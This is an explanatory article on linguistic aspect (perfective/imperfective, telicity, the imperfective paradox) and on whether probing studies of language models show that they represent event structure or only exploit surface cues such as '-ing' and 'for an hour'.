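# Does predicting grammatical aspect show that a language model represents events?

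## Aspect, event structure and the claim under test

Grammatical aspect marks whether a sentence presents a situation as a complete whole or from somewhere inside it. English speakers choose between the two when they say "she built a shed" or "she was building a shed". Both sentences are in the past tense and could describe the same weekend, but "built" presents the job as done, while "was building" presents it as under way and leaves open whether she finished it.

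Language models, the programs behind chatbots, learn to predict words from large amounts of text, and they are good at choosing between verb forms that differ in aspect. Researchers can also train simple classifiers to recover aspect from a model's internal states. These results may mean that the model represents what sort of event a sentence describes, including whether the event has an endpoint and whether that endpoint was reached. But they could also arise if the model has only learned which words tend to go with which verb forms. Distinguishing these explanations requires some linguistics.

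### Perfective and imperfective

*Perfective* aspect presents a situation as a complete whole, while *imperfective* aspect presents it as ongoing, repeated or without its endpoints. English mostly makes the contrast with the simple past and the past progressive. Russian builds it into the verb itself, as two examples in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tense and Aspect* (2014) show. To say that a phone call interrupted Petr while he was writing a letter, a Russian speaker has to use the imperfective *pisal* ("was writing"). To say that Petr wrote the letter and took it to the post office, the speaker has to use the perfective *napisal* ("wrote"). The *pisal* sentence is true even if Petr never finished the letter.

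Mandarin makes similar distinctions with particles. *A Kind Introduction to Lexical and Grammatical Aspect* (Friedrich, Xue and Palmer, 2022) explains that *le* after the verb "enter" conveys that someone has entered the room, while *zhèngzài* before it conveys that they are on their way in. The survey also notes that the English progressive does not always describe something in progress. "I am eating an apple" does, but "I am going to Paris" can describe next month's holiday. A progressive verb form is therefore decent but not conclusive evidence of imperfective meaning.

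The linguist Wolfgang Klein thinks that "viewing" a situation from inside is a metaphor where a definition is needed. Nobody can literally look at a situation, Klein (1995) points out in *A Simplest Analysis of the English Tense-Aspect System*. In *Is aspect time-relational?*, Klein (2014) adds that "completed" is no better by itself because it needs a reference time, since any finished event was unfinished a little earlier.

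His replacement uses three stretches of time: the time of utterance, the time of the situation, and the *topic time*, which is the time the speaker is making a claim about. LibreTexts' *Time of speaking, time of situation, and “topic time”* retells Klein's courtroom example, which shows why he needs topic time. A judge asks a witness what they saw when they looked into a room. The witness answers that there was a book on the table, and that it was in Russian. The book is presumably still in Russian, but the past tense limits the claim to the moment when the witness looked.

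Tense, on this account, relates the topic time to the time of utterance. Aspect relates the topic time (TT) to the time of the situation (TSIT):

- imperfective: TT lies properly inside TSIT;
- perfective: TT includes TSIT.

In "When he came home, his wife was writing a letter", adapted from an example in LibreTexts, the homecoming sets the topic time (the time the speaker is talking about), which falls inside a longer stretch of writing. If "was writing" becomes "wrote", all of the writing falls inside the topic time, presumably the hour or so after the homecoming. Klein's *A Time-Relational Analysis of Russian Aspect* (1995) also defines the two Russian aspects in purely temporal terms, but its definition of the perfective is a bit looser. The topic time has to overlap both the situation and the time after it, so the end of the writing must fall within the topic time but the beginning need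 not. In every version, perfective aspect places the end of the situation within the topic time, which is a fact about the event's timing that a reader may or may not work out.

Klein concedes that relations between time spans leave out the verb's own meaning. For example, writing a letter and taking a nap end in different ways.

### Lexical aspect and telicity

*Lexical aspect* is the temporal type of the situation that a verb phrase describes. The philosopher Zeno Vendler proposed the four standard classes in 1957.

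| Class | Does anything happen? | Does it take time? | Built-in endpoint? | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | no | lasts | no | know the answer, be beautiful |
| Activity | yes | yes | no | run, push a cart |
| Accomplishment | yes | yes | yes | build a shed, draw a circle |
| Achievement | yes | a moment | yes | reach the summit, win a race |

The fourth column shows *telicity*. "Build a shed" is telic because the activity is complete once the shed exists. "Run" is atelic: a runner can stop at any time, but there is no point at which the running is complete. The usual test uses time adverbials. People draw a circle *in* ten minutes and push a cart *for* ten minutes, and swapping the prepositions sounds wrong unless context forces a special reading.

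Linguists after Vendler found that telicity depends on what a verb combines with, so his classes mostly don't belong to verbs themselves, although he wrote as if they did. "She ate an apple" is telic, but "she ate apples" is not. Manfred Krifka's explanation, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, links this difference to a property of the noun. A predicate is *cumulative* if, whenever it holds of x and of y, it holds of x and y together. It is *quantized* if, whenever it holds of x, it holds of no proper part of x. "Apples" is cumulative, since apples plus more apples are still apples. "An apple" is quantized, since no proper part of an apple is an apple. Eating consumes its object bit by bit, so "eat apples" is also cumulative and "eat an apple" is also quantized. Two events of eating apples together count as eating apples, but half of an event of eating an apple does not count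 as eating an apple.

Adverbials can change telicity too. "She mowed the lawn" naturally means that she got to the end of it. "She mowed the lawn for an hour" drops that implication, and the grass by the fence may still be long. Filip (2021), in *Lexical Aspect (Aktionsart)*, gives many more such cases:

- The subject can matter. One guest arrives in an hour, but guests arrive for an hour.
- The verb can matter with everything else held fixed. It is fine to say that Kim ate two bagels in an hour, and odd to say that Kim carried two bagels in an hour.
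- So can the sense of the verb. Playing a sonata has an endpoint, and playing a piano has none.

Grammar sometimes isn't enough to work out a sentence's aspect. "Pollini played Opus 111 for two weeks" has to mean that he played it repeatedly, but a reader can only infer this by knowing that Opus 111 is a Beethoven sonata of about 25 minutes. So neither people nor machines can, in general, read telicity from a single word.

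*Boundedness*, a separate notion, is whether a sentence in its context presents the action as reaching a limit, whatever the limit is. Researchers use the term inconsistently. As Friedrich and colleagues note, some use it as another name for telicity, while work on a classifier for French verbs used it for whether the endpoint had actually occurred. An example about a lawn shows how these notions differ.

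| Sentence | Grammatical aspect | Telicity | Boundedness | Did she finish the lawn? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She mowed the lawn. | perfective | telic | bounded by the lawn | yes |
| She mowed the lawn for an hour. | perfective | atelic | bounded by the clock | unknown |
| She was mowing the lawn. | imperfective | telic | unbounded | unknown |
| She was mowing. | imperfective | atelic | unbounded | no lawn mentioned |

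A classifier that sorts these four sentences correctly by grammatical aspect could get the last column wrong every time.

### The imperfective paradox

Grammatical aspect and telicity visibly interact in a puzzle called the imperfective paradox. If she was running, then she ran, but if she was building a shed, it does not follow that she built one. The sentence leaves open whether she finished it. This is not strictly a paradox, but it was a problem for early formal theories, on which a past progressive was true exactly when the plain verb had been true over some earlier interval. That rule correctly makes the running inference valid, but it wrongly makes the shed inference valid too.

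The usual explanation of the difference is the *sub-interval property*. A verb phrase has this property if, whenever it is true of an interval, it is also true of every interval inside that one. If she was running at noon yesterday, then in Klein's terms the topic time around noon lies inside a longer stretch of running. Because "run" has the property, she also ran during the topic time, which is in the past, so "she ran" is true. "Build a shed" lacks the property. If the job takes a weekend, she does some sawing and hammering on Saturday morning but doesn't build a whole shed in that time, so the step from the longer interval to the shorter one fails.

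The property as Michael Bennett and Barbara Partee first stated it in 1972 was also too strong for running, because it covered every moment inside the interval. Filip explains that you can't tell from a single frozen frame of someone lifting a foot whether they are running, walking or just lifting a foot. David Dowty's version therefore covers only sufficiently large sub-intervals. How large they must be depends on the verb and the context, and nobody has a general rule for it. The inference about running still holds under Dowty's version, because when someone is in the middle of a run, enough of it has normally already happened.

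"She was building a shed" can be true even if no shed ever appears, but then there is no complete shed-building for the topic time to lie inside. Dowty proposed that the sentence is true if she finishes the shed in every *inertia world*, a possible world that is exactly like ours up to the moment in question and then continues in the way most compatible with what has happened so far. Our own world need not be an inertia world, so the sentence doesn't entail that she finishes the shed.

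Critics have gone after the idea that inertia worlds are the ones where things take their normal course. A man was crossing the street when a truck hit him, and a moment before impact the truck was centimetres away and could not have stopped. No normal continuation gets him to the far kerb, yet he was certainly crossing. Terence Parsons offered an alternative without other worlds. He splits an event into a development phase and a culmination, and writes the difference into the logic:

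- "Mary drew a circle": there is a drawing *e* by Mary, of a circle, and *e* culminates at a past time, Cul(*e*, *t*);
- "Mary was drawing a circle": the same, except that *e* only holds at that time, Hold(*e*, *t*).

Cul does not follow from Hold, which blocks the unwanted inference. But the analysis requires the circle Mary was drawing to exist in some sense even if she never closed it, and Parsons leaves the difference between Cul and Hold to intuition.

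We can ask about language models without settling this dispute, and a model could draw the right conclusions without containing anything like either theory. Both theories agree that any solution must distinguish whether an event has an endpoint from whether it reached that endpoint. Here, "event structure" mostly means those two facts.

The paradox is also a good test because the verb ending reveals little about which conclusions follow. Someone who "was running" has run, but someone who "was building a shed" may never have built one. A single rule for short, sudden events would also fail. In Filip's examples, a train that was arriving at the station may never have arrived (it split in two and crashed), whereas someone who is knocking at the door has already knocked. Researchers have tested models on such inferences directly.

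### Hidden states, probes and interventions

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its input layer, the *embedding layer*, gives each token a vector (a list of numbers) that does not depend on the surrounding tokens, so "building" gets the same vector in "was building a shed" and "the building burned down". Later layers mix in information from the rest of the text. The vector a layer computes for a token is the token's *hidden state* at that layer. The model uses the final hidden states to compute probabilities for the words that could come next or fill a gap.

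A *probe* is a small classifier trained to predict a property from hidden states. A linear probe takes a hidden state *h*, computes the weighted sum *w·h* + *b*, and predicts, say, "imperfective" if the result is positive. If a probe does well on sentences it wasn't trained on, the property is *decodable* from the hidden states, and *linearly* decodable if a linear probe is enough.

In an *intervention*, researchers deliberately change hidden states during a run to see how the output changes. They might add to *h* a vector that points from typical perfective sentences towards typical imperfective ones. If the output then changes in the way expected for that property, the model *uses* the information.

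### What "the model predicts aspect" can mean

"The model predicts aspect" can mean two things. One is that the model picks a verb form, for example by giving "was writing" a higher probability than "wrote" after "When the phone rang, Petr". The other is that a probe outputs the label "imperfective" when researchers feed it the model's hidden states. Picking a verb form is the model's own behaviour, learned without linguists' labels, whereas a probe's success is due partly to the probe and partly to the people who labelled its training sentences.

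Much older work blurs the distinction because researchers retrained an entire model, often BERT, a late-2010s model that fills in missing words, to output aspect labels. Friedrich and colleagues surveyed this work in 2022. On a benchmark that sorts clauses into types such as events, states and generic statements, the best system had an F1 score (a combined measure of false alarms and misses, with 100 as perfect) of 79.1, against an estimated 78.6 for people. A similar system scored 70.7 when its training text came only from other genres. Friedrich and colleagues also observed that most verbs either have one reading or strongly favour one, and that models memorise the favoured reading. They thought it unclear whether the models captured aspect at all. That was a fair judgement on the evidence they had, because a model that had memorised each verb's usual reading could match the human score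 if the test verbs mostly had their usual readings.

So it helps to write out separately four claims that people often run together:

1. The model *predicts* aspect: it picks the right verb form for the context.
2. Aspect is *decodable*: a probe can recover it from hidden states.
3. The model *uses* the decodable information: changing it changes the output as aspect would predict.
4. What the model uses is *event structure*: the information concerns the event's endpoint and whether the event reached it.

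Each step up this list needs its own evidence. A model could favour "was writing" after "when the phone rang" simply because progressives are common after clauses like that. Something in its hidden states must then raise the probability of "was", but that is much less than a probe would need to sort arbitrary sentences by telicity or boundedness. A probe can also recover information that no later layer uses, so decoding a distinction does not show that the model uses it. Suppose an intervention does switch the model from "was building" to "built", but its answer to "Is there a shed now?" stays the same. The researchers have then found a way to control verb forms, but they still don't know whether the model also represents the building of the shed.

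### Three rival hypotheses

The question concerns what a text model computes from words. Its evidence consists entirely of words, but it doesn't follow that it can track only words. A person reading about a stranger's shed may have seen sheds before, but they too have only the words on the page to tell them whether this one was finished, and they can still work it out.

A *surface cue* is a word, ending or word order that correlates with an aspect label, and that a model can exploit without working out the event's structure. "-ing" is one, and so is "for an hour". An *event representation* would be an internal state that stands for properties of the described event, that different wordings lead to, and that guides different conclusions. Consider "she was building a shed when the money ran out", "she got as far as the walls of the shed", and "the shed never got its roof". They share little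 vocabulary beyond the shed itself, and only one of them has a progressive verb. A model with an event representation would end up in a similar state after all three, and that state would bear on whether there is a shed to paint, whether she might go back to the job, and whether "the shed she built" is a sensible way to continue. (How similar, and how many conclusions, is a matter of criteria, which need an argument of their own.)

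There are then three hypotheses. On the surface-cue hypothesis, the model predicts verb forms from surface cues, and a successful probe detects those same cues. Performance should drop when the usual cues are missing or misleading, as "mowed" is in "mowed the lawn for an hour" if the model has learned to treat "mowed the lawn" as finished. On the idle-structure hypothesis, the hidden states contain information about endpoints, which a probe finds even when the cues are controlled for, but the model's output doesn't depend on it. Intervening on that information should then leave the model's conclusions unchanged. On the used-structure hypothesis, changing the model's internal representation of whether the event reached its endpoint, without changing the text, should change the model's later conclusions about the shed, even for wordings that the researchers never used to find the information.

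A model may well represent event structure for some sentences and not for others. It could rely on cues for common verbs with one dominant reading and still compute something closer to event structure for "played Opus 111 for two weeks". It could also handle the common verbs properly and guess at the rare ones. The average score on a test set of mostly common verbs would be much the same in either case.

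## What probes find when they look for aspect

As of 2022, Friedrich and colleagues knew of no study that had probed a language model for telicity. Researchers have since probed models for telicity and several other kinds of aspect label, with results ranging from nearly perfect to poor. Much of this variation seems to arise because some labels are clear from the verb form alone, while others depend on the whole clause.

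### Progressives and perfects

In *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* (2025), Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues probed two small chat models from 2024, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. They sorted sentences into the four English verb patterns that grammar books call aspects:

| Label | Example | Form of "have"? | "-ing"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | She drove her car. | no | no |
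| Progressive | She was driving her car. | no | yes |
| Perfect | She had driven her car. | yes | no |
| Perfect progressive | She had been driving her car. | yes | yes |

These labels match perfective and imperfective only roughly. "Perfect" is just the name of the pattern with "have". "Simple" includes "she drove her car", which presents the drive as complete, and "she drives her car", which usually describes a habit. So a probe that gets every label right has sorted sentences by verb pattern, not by whether they are perfective or imperfective.

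The researchers wanted sentences with exactly one verb, so that each would have one clear label. They found 692 in PropBank, a hand-labeled collection of mostly newspaper text, and had GPT-4o write more examples of the rarer patterns, bringing the total to 1,543. After discarding some examples of the more common patterns, they had 261 training sentences for each aspect label. Their 281 test sentences, about 70 for each aspect, came from a separate benchmark, BIG-bench.

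A sentence has one hidden state per token at each layer, but the probe needs a single vector. Klerings and colleagues add up the hidden states of all *N* tokens and scale the sum by the sentence's length:

*h*(sentence) = (*h*₁ + *h*₂ + … + *h*_N) / √*N*

A linear probe then scores each label from this vector and predicts the one with the highest score. At the best layer, the probes reach an F1 score of 0.98 for aspect in both models (1 is perfect) and 1.0 for tense. For the twelve combinations of tense and aspect, such as past progressive, the best scores are 0.93 in Llama and 0.92 in Qwen.

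Klerings and colleagues also measured the angle between tense and aspect in the models' hidden states. For each label, they computed a direction that points towards the average sentence with that label but gives less weight to dimensions in which those sentences vary a lot. Subtracting the "past" direction from the "future" one gives a tense axis, and subtracting "perfect" from "progressive" gives an aspect axis. The cosine between the two axes was 0.02, where 0 means a right angle and 1 means the same direction. The average over all such pairs of axes was 0.045 in Llama and 0.118 in Qwen.

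The tense and aspect axes are nearly at right angles, so moving a sentence's representation along the tense axis barely changes its position on the aspect axis. This fits the grammar, since English can combine any tense with any aspect. But two random directions in a space with several thousand dimensions are also nearly at right angles. The finding rules out a single shared axis for tense and aspect, without showing what the aspect axis tracks.

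### What a sum of embeddings contains

The study's most informative result is that the probes already score above 0.90 for both tense and aspect at the embedding layer, before the model has begun processing the sentence.

At that layer each token *x* has a fixed vector *e*(*x*), so the score for a label works out as

score = *b* + (*w·e*(*x*₁) + *w·e*(*x*₂) + … + *w·e*(*x*_N)) / √*N*

Each word piece adds a fixed number of points to each label, whatever surrounds it, so word order has no effect. Apart from capitalization, each label gets the same total for "she finished before the storm arrived" and "the storm arrived before she finished", although only the first establishes that she finished.

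A sum of that kind is nearly enough to distinguish these four labels. As the table shows, two facts identify each one: whether the verb pattern has a form of "have" and whether it has "-ing". Llama splits "snowing" into the tokens "snow" and "ing", so the ending has its own vector. Where a form such as "writing" is a single token, its vector presumably resembles those of other "-ing" forms. A probe that gives points to "perfect" for "had", to "progressive" for "-ing", and to "perfect progressive" when both appear will label most one-verb sentences correctly without using any information about endpoints.

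The remaining gain, from the embedding layer to the best layer, is less than 0.08. If we treat F1 as accuracy, which is about right for such a balanced test set, that is at most about 22 of the 281 sentences. Counting word pieces fails in obvious ways that could account for these. "She has a shed" contains "has" but isn't a perfect, and "the building burned down" contains "-ing" but isn't a progressive. In "she's gone" and "she's going", the same "'s" stands for two different verbs. Later layers can use the surrounding words to tell these cases apart.

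Klerings and colleagues explain the gain by noting that many tenses and aspects span several tokens. That seems right, but the sum of embeddings already contains all of those tokens. It doesn't record which of them belong together, so the gain is some evidence that the models work out grammatical relations between words.

It can't be evidence that they work out event structure, because the labels don't depend on event structure. "She was building a shed" and "she was running" are both progressive, for example. A probe with perfect information about endpoints would do no better on this test. (The 0.98 is also the best result out of dozens of layers, which probably flatters it slightly.)

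The study's plots have the same problem. They show Qwen's hidden states forming three clusters by tense and four by aspect, but both plots use the embedding layer, where sums of word pieces would produce such clusters by themselves. Klerings and colleagues conclude that the models' representations "go beyond surface-level pattern recognition" based partly on these plots and partly on steering experiments, which intervene on the model while it writes and are a different kind of evidence.

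A less prominent result is better evidence that the models process verb patterns. Klerings and colleagues also trained probes on the hidden state of the last token alone. These probes did slightly worse than the probes on sums, and they did well only in the earlier middle layers. But the last token is usually a full stop, whose embedding is the same every time, so whatever a probe recovers from it must have come from the rest of the sentence. The model has therefore carried information about the verb pattern forward to the end. *Probing the Category of Verbal Aspect in Transformer Language Models* (Katinskaia and Yangarber, 2024) found Russian aspect mostly in the final layers of BERT and RoBERTa, so the layers that matter may depend on the language and the model.

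### Probing one token at a time

Summing over a sentence hides where in the sentence the information is. In the blog post *Scanning Machine Brains*, Alvin Chen (2025) kept the positions separate and trained probes to distinguish states, such as knowing the answer, from dynamic situations, such as building a shed. This is a distinction of lexical aspect, and English has no verb ending for it.

Chen used 3,967 training sentences and 938 test sentences from SitEnt, a dataset in which most sentences describe a single event. In each sentence he took the first token of the verb and up to ten tokens on either side, and trained a separate probe for every position at every layer. BERT-large has 24 layers plus the embedding layer, so he trained 25 × 21 = 525 probes. He repeated this with ModernBERT, a newer model of the same type, and with small neural networks in place of linear probes.

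No single probe did particularly well. Probes near the verb did better than those farther away, and intermediate layers seemed to do better than the first and last ones, although the best layer changed from run to run. Surprisingly, probes at the token just before the verb often did better than probes at the token right after the verb's first token, even though the latter is sometimes part of the verb.

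BERT's layers mix information in both directions, so in a middle layer the hidden state of the word before the verb can contain information about the verb. This would help explain why a probe on that word does well there. But in a few runs the probe also did well at the embedding layer, sometimes better than a probe on the verb itself at the output layer. Mixing can't explain that result, because at the embedding layer BERT's vector for a token reflects only which token it is and where it stands in the sentence.

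Such a probe classifies a verb without access to it, so it must rely on which words tend to come before stative and dynamic verbs. For example, stative verbs usually don't take the progressive ("I am knowing" is wrong), so "was" directly before a main verb suggests that the verb is dynamic. Chen similarly guesses that the preceding token may correlate with a part of speech that affects the verb's meaning.

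Chen points out that a powerful enough probe can learn the right labels from what is essentially noise, and that probing shows only correlation. The models may not represent aspect where his probes succeed, or anywhere. He ran no controls for probes learning from noise because he wanted to build an aspect classifier, and for that purpose it doesn't matter why a probe works. Some of the ModernBERT probes also failed for technical reasons.

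Chen wanted to use minimal pairs. Researchers who study grammatical number can change "the authors are" to "the author is" and know they have changed only the number. Chen couldn't find an equally reliable edit for aspect in English. Adding "for an hour" to "I mowed the lawn" changes the aspect of the sentence but leaves the verb the same.

### Telicity scales

Neither study looked for endpoints. Li, Chersoni and Hsu (2024) did, in *Investigating Aspect Features in Contextualized Embeddings with Semantic Scales and Distributional Similarity*, using two models that were already old by then, BERT-base and GPT-2. They avoided training a probe and built a scale for each property out of the models' own vectors. For telicity the steps were:

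1. List 50 accomplishment verbs (telic) and 50 activity verbs (atelic). ChatGPT suggested the verbs and the researchers checked them.
2. Represent each verb by the average of its hidden states in 20 sentences from the British National Corpus.
3. Pick three verbs from each list, take the difference between every telic and every atelic vector, and average the nine differences. Call the result *s*.
4. Project each remaining verb *v* onto the scale by computing *v·s* / ‖*s*‖, and test whether the 47 telic verbs and the 47 atelic ones get different scores as groups.

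They built a stativity scale in the same way from states and activities, and a durativity scale (whether the event takes time) from accomplishments and achievements.

In BERT, the stativity and telicity scales separated their two groups at all 12 layers. In GPT-2, the stativity scale did so at every layer, and the telicity scale did so at every layer but the last. The durativity scale showed significant differences at only six of BERT's layers and seven of GPT-2's. *About Time* (Metheniti, Van de Cruys and Hathout, 2022) had also found information about telicity in the vectors of models not fine-tuned for the task, with some bias from verb tense and word order.

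A scale built from three verbs on each side leaves little room for a classifier to learn the answer by itself, an advantage over the probes above. But averaging over 20 sentences gives each verb a single score, which hides differences between its uses. "Draw" is on the activity list and gets the same score whether people in the sentences are drawing for an hour or drawing a circle, though drawing a circle is a standard example of an accomplishment.

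The two lists also differ in ways unrelated to endpoints. The accomplishments include "digitize", "refurbish" and "synthesize", which nearly always take an object and belong to technical or office prose. The activities include "giggle", "nap" and "jog", which mostly take no object and don't belong to that kind of prose. Li and colleagues chose pairs of classes that share their other aspectual properties, but this doesn't control for transitivity or subject matter, so a scale that measured either one might also separate the lists.

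Their second experiment tests the imperfective paradox on verbs in sentences. They took 100 sentences with telic verbs and 100 with atelic verbs, all in the simple past, and put each into the past progressive, changing almost nothing else. They then compared the verb's hidden states in the two versions, such as those at "built" and "building". Since the progressive entails the simple past only for atelic verbs, they expected the hidden states to be more similar for atelic verbs than for telic ones.

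In BERT, the difference was in the expected direction at every layer, but by cosine similarity it was significant only in the first four. With a rank-based measure of similarity, it was also significant in the fifth and last layers. In GPT-2, the difference was in the opposite direction, with telic verbs more similar at nearly every layer by cosine similarity. With the rank-based measure, it was significant only in the last layer, again opposite to the expected direction.

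Li and colleagues suggest that context interferes with BERT's representations in its later layers, and that GPT-2's vectors lie in a narrow cone, which pushes all cosines towards 1. They also mention that GPT-2's hidden states contain no information about later tokens, which seems the more serious problem. In "the children were building a sandcastle", the hidden state at "building" can't reflect the sandcastle, because that word comes later. Telicity often depends on the object, so GPT-2's verb vectors can't in general contain the information the test requires.

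That explanation does not apply to BERT's later layers. It would also be surprising to find telicity that depends on the clause in the early layers, where vectors still largely reflect the individual word. The gap could come from the verbs themselves, for instance if "danced" and "dancing" have more similar embeddings than "built" and "building".

Similarity is also a poor stand-in for entailment because it is symmetric and entailment isn't. A small component of the vector could also represent whether the children finished the sandcastle while hardly affecting the cosine. Ma and Miyao (2026) relied on a similar cosine comparison in *The Imperfective Paradox in Large Language Models*, but they ran it in BERT-base, not in any of the seven newer models whose inferences they tested.

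Another difficulty is that changing a verb's form can change the event described as well as the view of it, as some of the sentences that behaved unexpectedly show. One was "We were shopping in village stores as we went along". The progressive suggests shopping that lasted the whole walk, while "we shopped in village stores as we went along" suggests several quick stops, although "shop" counts as atelic in both. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that people disagree about whether particular progressives entail the simple past, so a yes-or-no answer for each verb class may be too simple.

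### When the verb form does not settle the label

*Enhancing Structured Meaning Representations with Aspect Classification* (Post, Bontempo and colleagues, 2026) uses labels much closer to event structure. The paper adds aspect labels to Uniform Meaning Representation, which represents a sentence's meaning as a graph. An event that reaches a result is a *Performance*. One that ends without reaching a result is an *Endeavor*, and one still under way at the time in question is an *Activity*. Three other labels cover states, habits and events whose beginning or end is unclear, and a seventh marks expressions that don't describe an event.

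The guidelines classify "The cat walked along the fence" as an Endeavor. Adding "in 2 minutes" makes it a Performance, although the verb form is still "walked".

Their dataset has 1,473 labels in 476 sentences. As a baseline for future work, they ran each sentence through Llama-3.1-8B, averaged the token vectors and trained a small neural network to predict the label from the average. They also prompted language models to do the task.

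| Method | Accuracy | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, prompted without examples | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| Network on Llama-3.1-8B's vectors | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| GPT-5mini, prompted without examples | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| One human annotator's first attempt | 0.84 | 0.76 |

Macro F1 gives rare labels the same weight as common ones. The most common label makes up about 35% of the dataset, so an accuracy of 0.45 is only modestly better than always guessing that label.

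Hidden states from essentially the same model thus gave 0.98 for verb patterns and 0.27 for these labels. At least part of that gap comes from how the tests were set up rather than from event structure. Klerings and colleagues had four labels with equal numbers of examples, while Post and colleagues had seven, the rarest with only 18 examples in the dataset. The test sentences also contain about three and a half labelled items each, and every item in a sentence gets the same averaged vector. If a sentence describes both a state and a Performance, the network has to give them the same label and must get at least one wrong.

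Post and colleagues' experiment doesn't establish their conclusion that embeddings alone are insufficient for capturing aspect, because its design would have produced low scores even if each verb's own hidden state encoded its aspect correctly.

The labels are also hard for people. The first two annotators agreed on 74.1% of cases. In a practice round, annotators labelled states with an accuracy of 0.82 and Endeavors with 0.11. Sometimes the sentence doesn't contain the answer. One example is an instruction to place red blocks, from players building together in the video game Minecraft. Whether the placing has an endpoint depends on how many blocks the players have, which the sentence doesn't mention. "Clap your hands" could mean a single clap, which is over once the hands meet, or applause, which has no natural end.

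We can tell which kind of label a study has used by checking whether someone could assign it from the verb and its auxiliaries alone. They always could for the four patterns in Klerings and colleagues' study, because the researchers chose sentences for which this was true. They usually could for states and dynamic situations, because most verbs strongly favour one reading. They often couldn't for telicity, or for telling a Performance from an Endeavor. Even "I ran" can describe a telic event in the right context, as Gantt, Glass and White (2021) point out in *Decomposing and Recomposing Event Structure*. For example, someone who runs the same loop every morning might say it on getting home to mean that they finished the loop.

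A label that depends on the whole clause in principle may still be predictable from the verb in a particular dataset. Kober, Alikhani and colleagues trained telicity classifiers for *Aspectuality Across Genre* (2020) on an older kind of word vector, which summarises the contexts a word appears in. The classifier was right 87.2% of the time when given only the verb's vector and 85.8% when given the full sentence. Always answering "telic" would have scored 82.0%. Kober and colleagues note that telic events often go with the past tense, so an inflected verb already carries a good deal of information about the label. They found only 295 sentences whose verbs occur with both labels.

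A probe's telicity score can be evidence about clauses, rather than verbs alone, only if the test set includes the same verb form with both labels, as in "ate an apple" and "ate apples". Even then, the probe may be detecting only the determiner, since "an" is enough to separate that pair. In *Modeling the Developmental Shift in Telicity Acquisition*, Xia, Kordjamshidi and Ke (2026) found that in children's speech, the presence of a determiner after the verb almost perfectly predicts telicity labels derived from GPT-2's word probabilities.

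## Surface cues that can stand in for event structure

Besides the determiner after the verb, surface cues to aspect include the verb itself, its tense, time phrases, adverbs of frequency, word order and, in Russian, certain governing verbs. People use most of these cues too, so finding that a model relies on one shows little by itself about whether the model represents events.

### The verb and its usual label

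The crudest way to predict aspect is to memorise each verb's usual label, so that "arrive" is always telic and "know" is always a state. *Aspectuality Across Genre* tests this on SitEnt, the dataset that Chen used for his probes, where only about 900 of the 4,500 verb types appear both as states and as events. A classifier that saw only the verb's word vector had an F1 score of 84.0 on states and 86.6 on events, and did slightly worse when it also saw the neighbouring words. When the researchers reduced the data so that each remaining verb had the two labels in roughly equal numbers, the verb-only scores fell to 44.0 and 62.4, and adding the neighbouring words raised them to 62.6 and 66.2. Context had not helped on the original data only because the verb alone was usually enough to predict the label.

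Metheniti and colleagues tested BERT and three related kinds of model, all from 2018 and 2019, on a wider range of cues. They had 6,173 English sentences labeled for telicity and 4,081 labeled for "duration", their term for the difference between states and actions. They retrained (fine-tuned) the models to output the labels and compared them with two simpler classifiers. The bag-of-words classifier uses only which words a sentence contains. The small convolutional network (CNN) processes runs of three to five words and gives each word a fixed vector. They also trained linear probes on the verb's hidden state at each layer of the models before fine-tuning. For French, they used machine translations of the English sentences.

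| Accuracy | Telicity, English | Duration, English | Telicity, French | Duration, French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| CNN | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| Probe, best layer | 0.79 | 0.90 | not tested | not tested |
| Best fine-tuned model | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.77 | 0.87 |

Always answering "atelic" would be right for 53% of the English telicity sentences. The CNN reaches 75% using only fixed word vectors and short runs of words, so these are enough to produce more than half of the best model's improvement over guessing. The probes score only four points higher than the CNN, although the comparison is a little unfair to them because a linear probe is a less flexible classifier. Probe accuracy didn't rise steadily through the layers. For telicity, some models peaked in the middle layers and again near the end.

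Metheniti and colleagues noticed a problem with the duration scores. Before they cleaned the data, nearly all the actions (1,843 of 1,881) came from a collection of image captions, and most of the states (1,860 of 2,279) came from a different collection. A classifier that could only tell which collection a sentence came from would be right about 89% of the time, roughly as often as the CNN and the probes.

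Metheniti and colleagues think their results on sentences they wrote themselves rule this out. The models recognised every action in these sentences and correctly classified "I disagree with you" as a state, but they also classified "Bread consists of flour, water and yeast" as an action. This looks more like evidence for the problem than against it, because bread is much more likely than disagreement to appear in an image caption. The French scores are even harder to interpret, because the researchers checked a sample of 200 translated sentences and found that only 73.5% of the labels were correct.

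In a result more favourable to the models, the best telicity model correctly classified 84% of the sentences whose verb forms never occurred in the fine-tuning data, against 87% of the others. (These figures cover about 1,700 test sentences, far more than the tenth of the data that the researchers set aside for testing, so it's unclear how they split the data.) Labels memorised during fine-tuning can't directly explain the 84%. But most of these verbs had appeared in the models' original training data, and "strolled" presumably has a vector close to that of "walked", so a label learned for one verb can carry over to others like it.

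### Tense

English speakers use the progressive less with telic verbs than with atelic ones. The tendency is stronger in young children, who mostly use the past tense with telic verbs ("broke", "made") and the progressive with atelic ones ("riding", "laughing"), according to earlier research that Xia and colleagues review. A model could therefore do well by treating the past tense as telic and the progressive as atelic, even though this confuses telicity with grammatical aspect.

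Metheniti and colleagues found this confusion in their models using minimal pairs. The models labelled both "The boy is eating an apple" and "The boy is eating apples" atelic, although eating one apple has an endpoint in any tense. Some models also mislabelled "I ate a fish for lunch at noon", but all of them labelled it telic when "ate" was changed to "had eaten". Both versions describe the same event, so the verb form must have changed the label.

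When both sentences in a pair were in the simple past, most models did better. They labelled "I drank the whole bottle" telic and "I drank juice" atelic, which they couldn't have done from the verb or tense. Yet every model labelled "The cat drank all the milk" atelic, though "all the milk" sets an endpoint just as "the whole bottle" does. The researchers wrote only a few dozen such sentences and reported selected examples, so we can't tell how often the models succeeded on this kind of contrast.

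### "In", "for" and "every Friday"

A model could also predict telicity from the preposition alone, labeling sentences with "for an hour" as atelic and sentences with "in an hour" as telic. This usually works, which is why linguists use these phrases to test for telicity. It fails when the phrase measures something other than the event. In "she lent him the mower for an hour", the lending takes only a moment, and the hour is how long he keeps the mower. "She will mow the lawn in an hour" usually means that she'll start an hour from now, and in "she hasn't mowed the lawn in years", the phrase measures a period without mowing.

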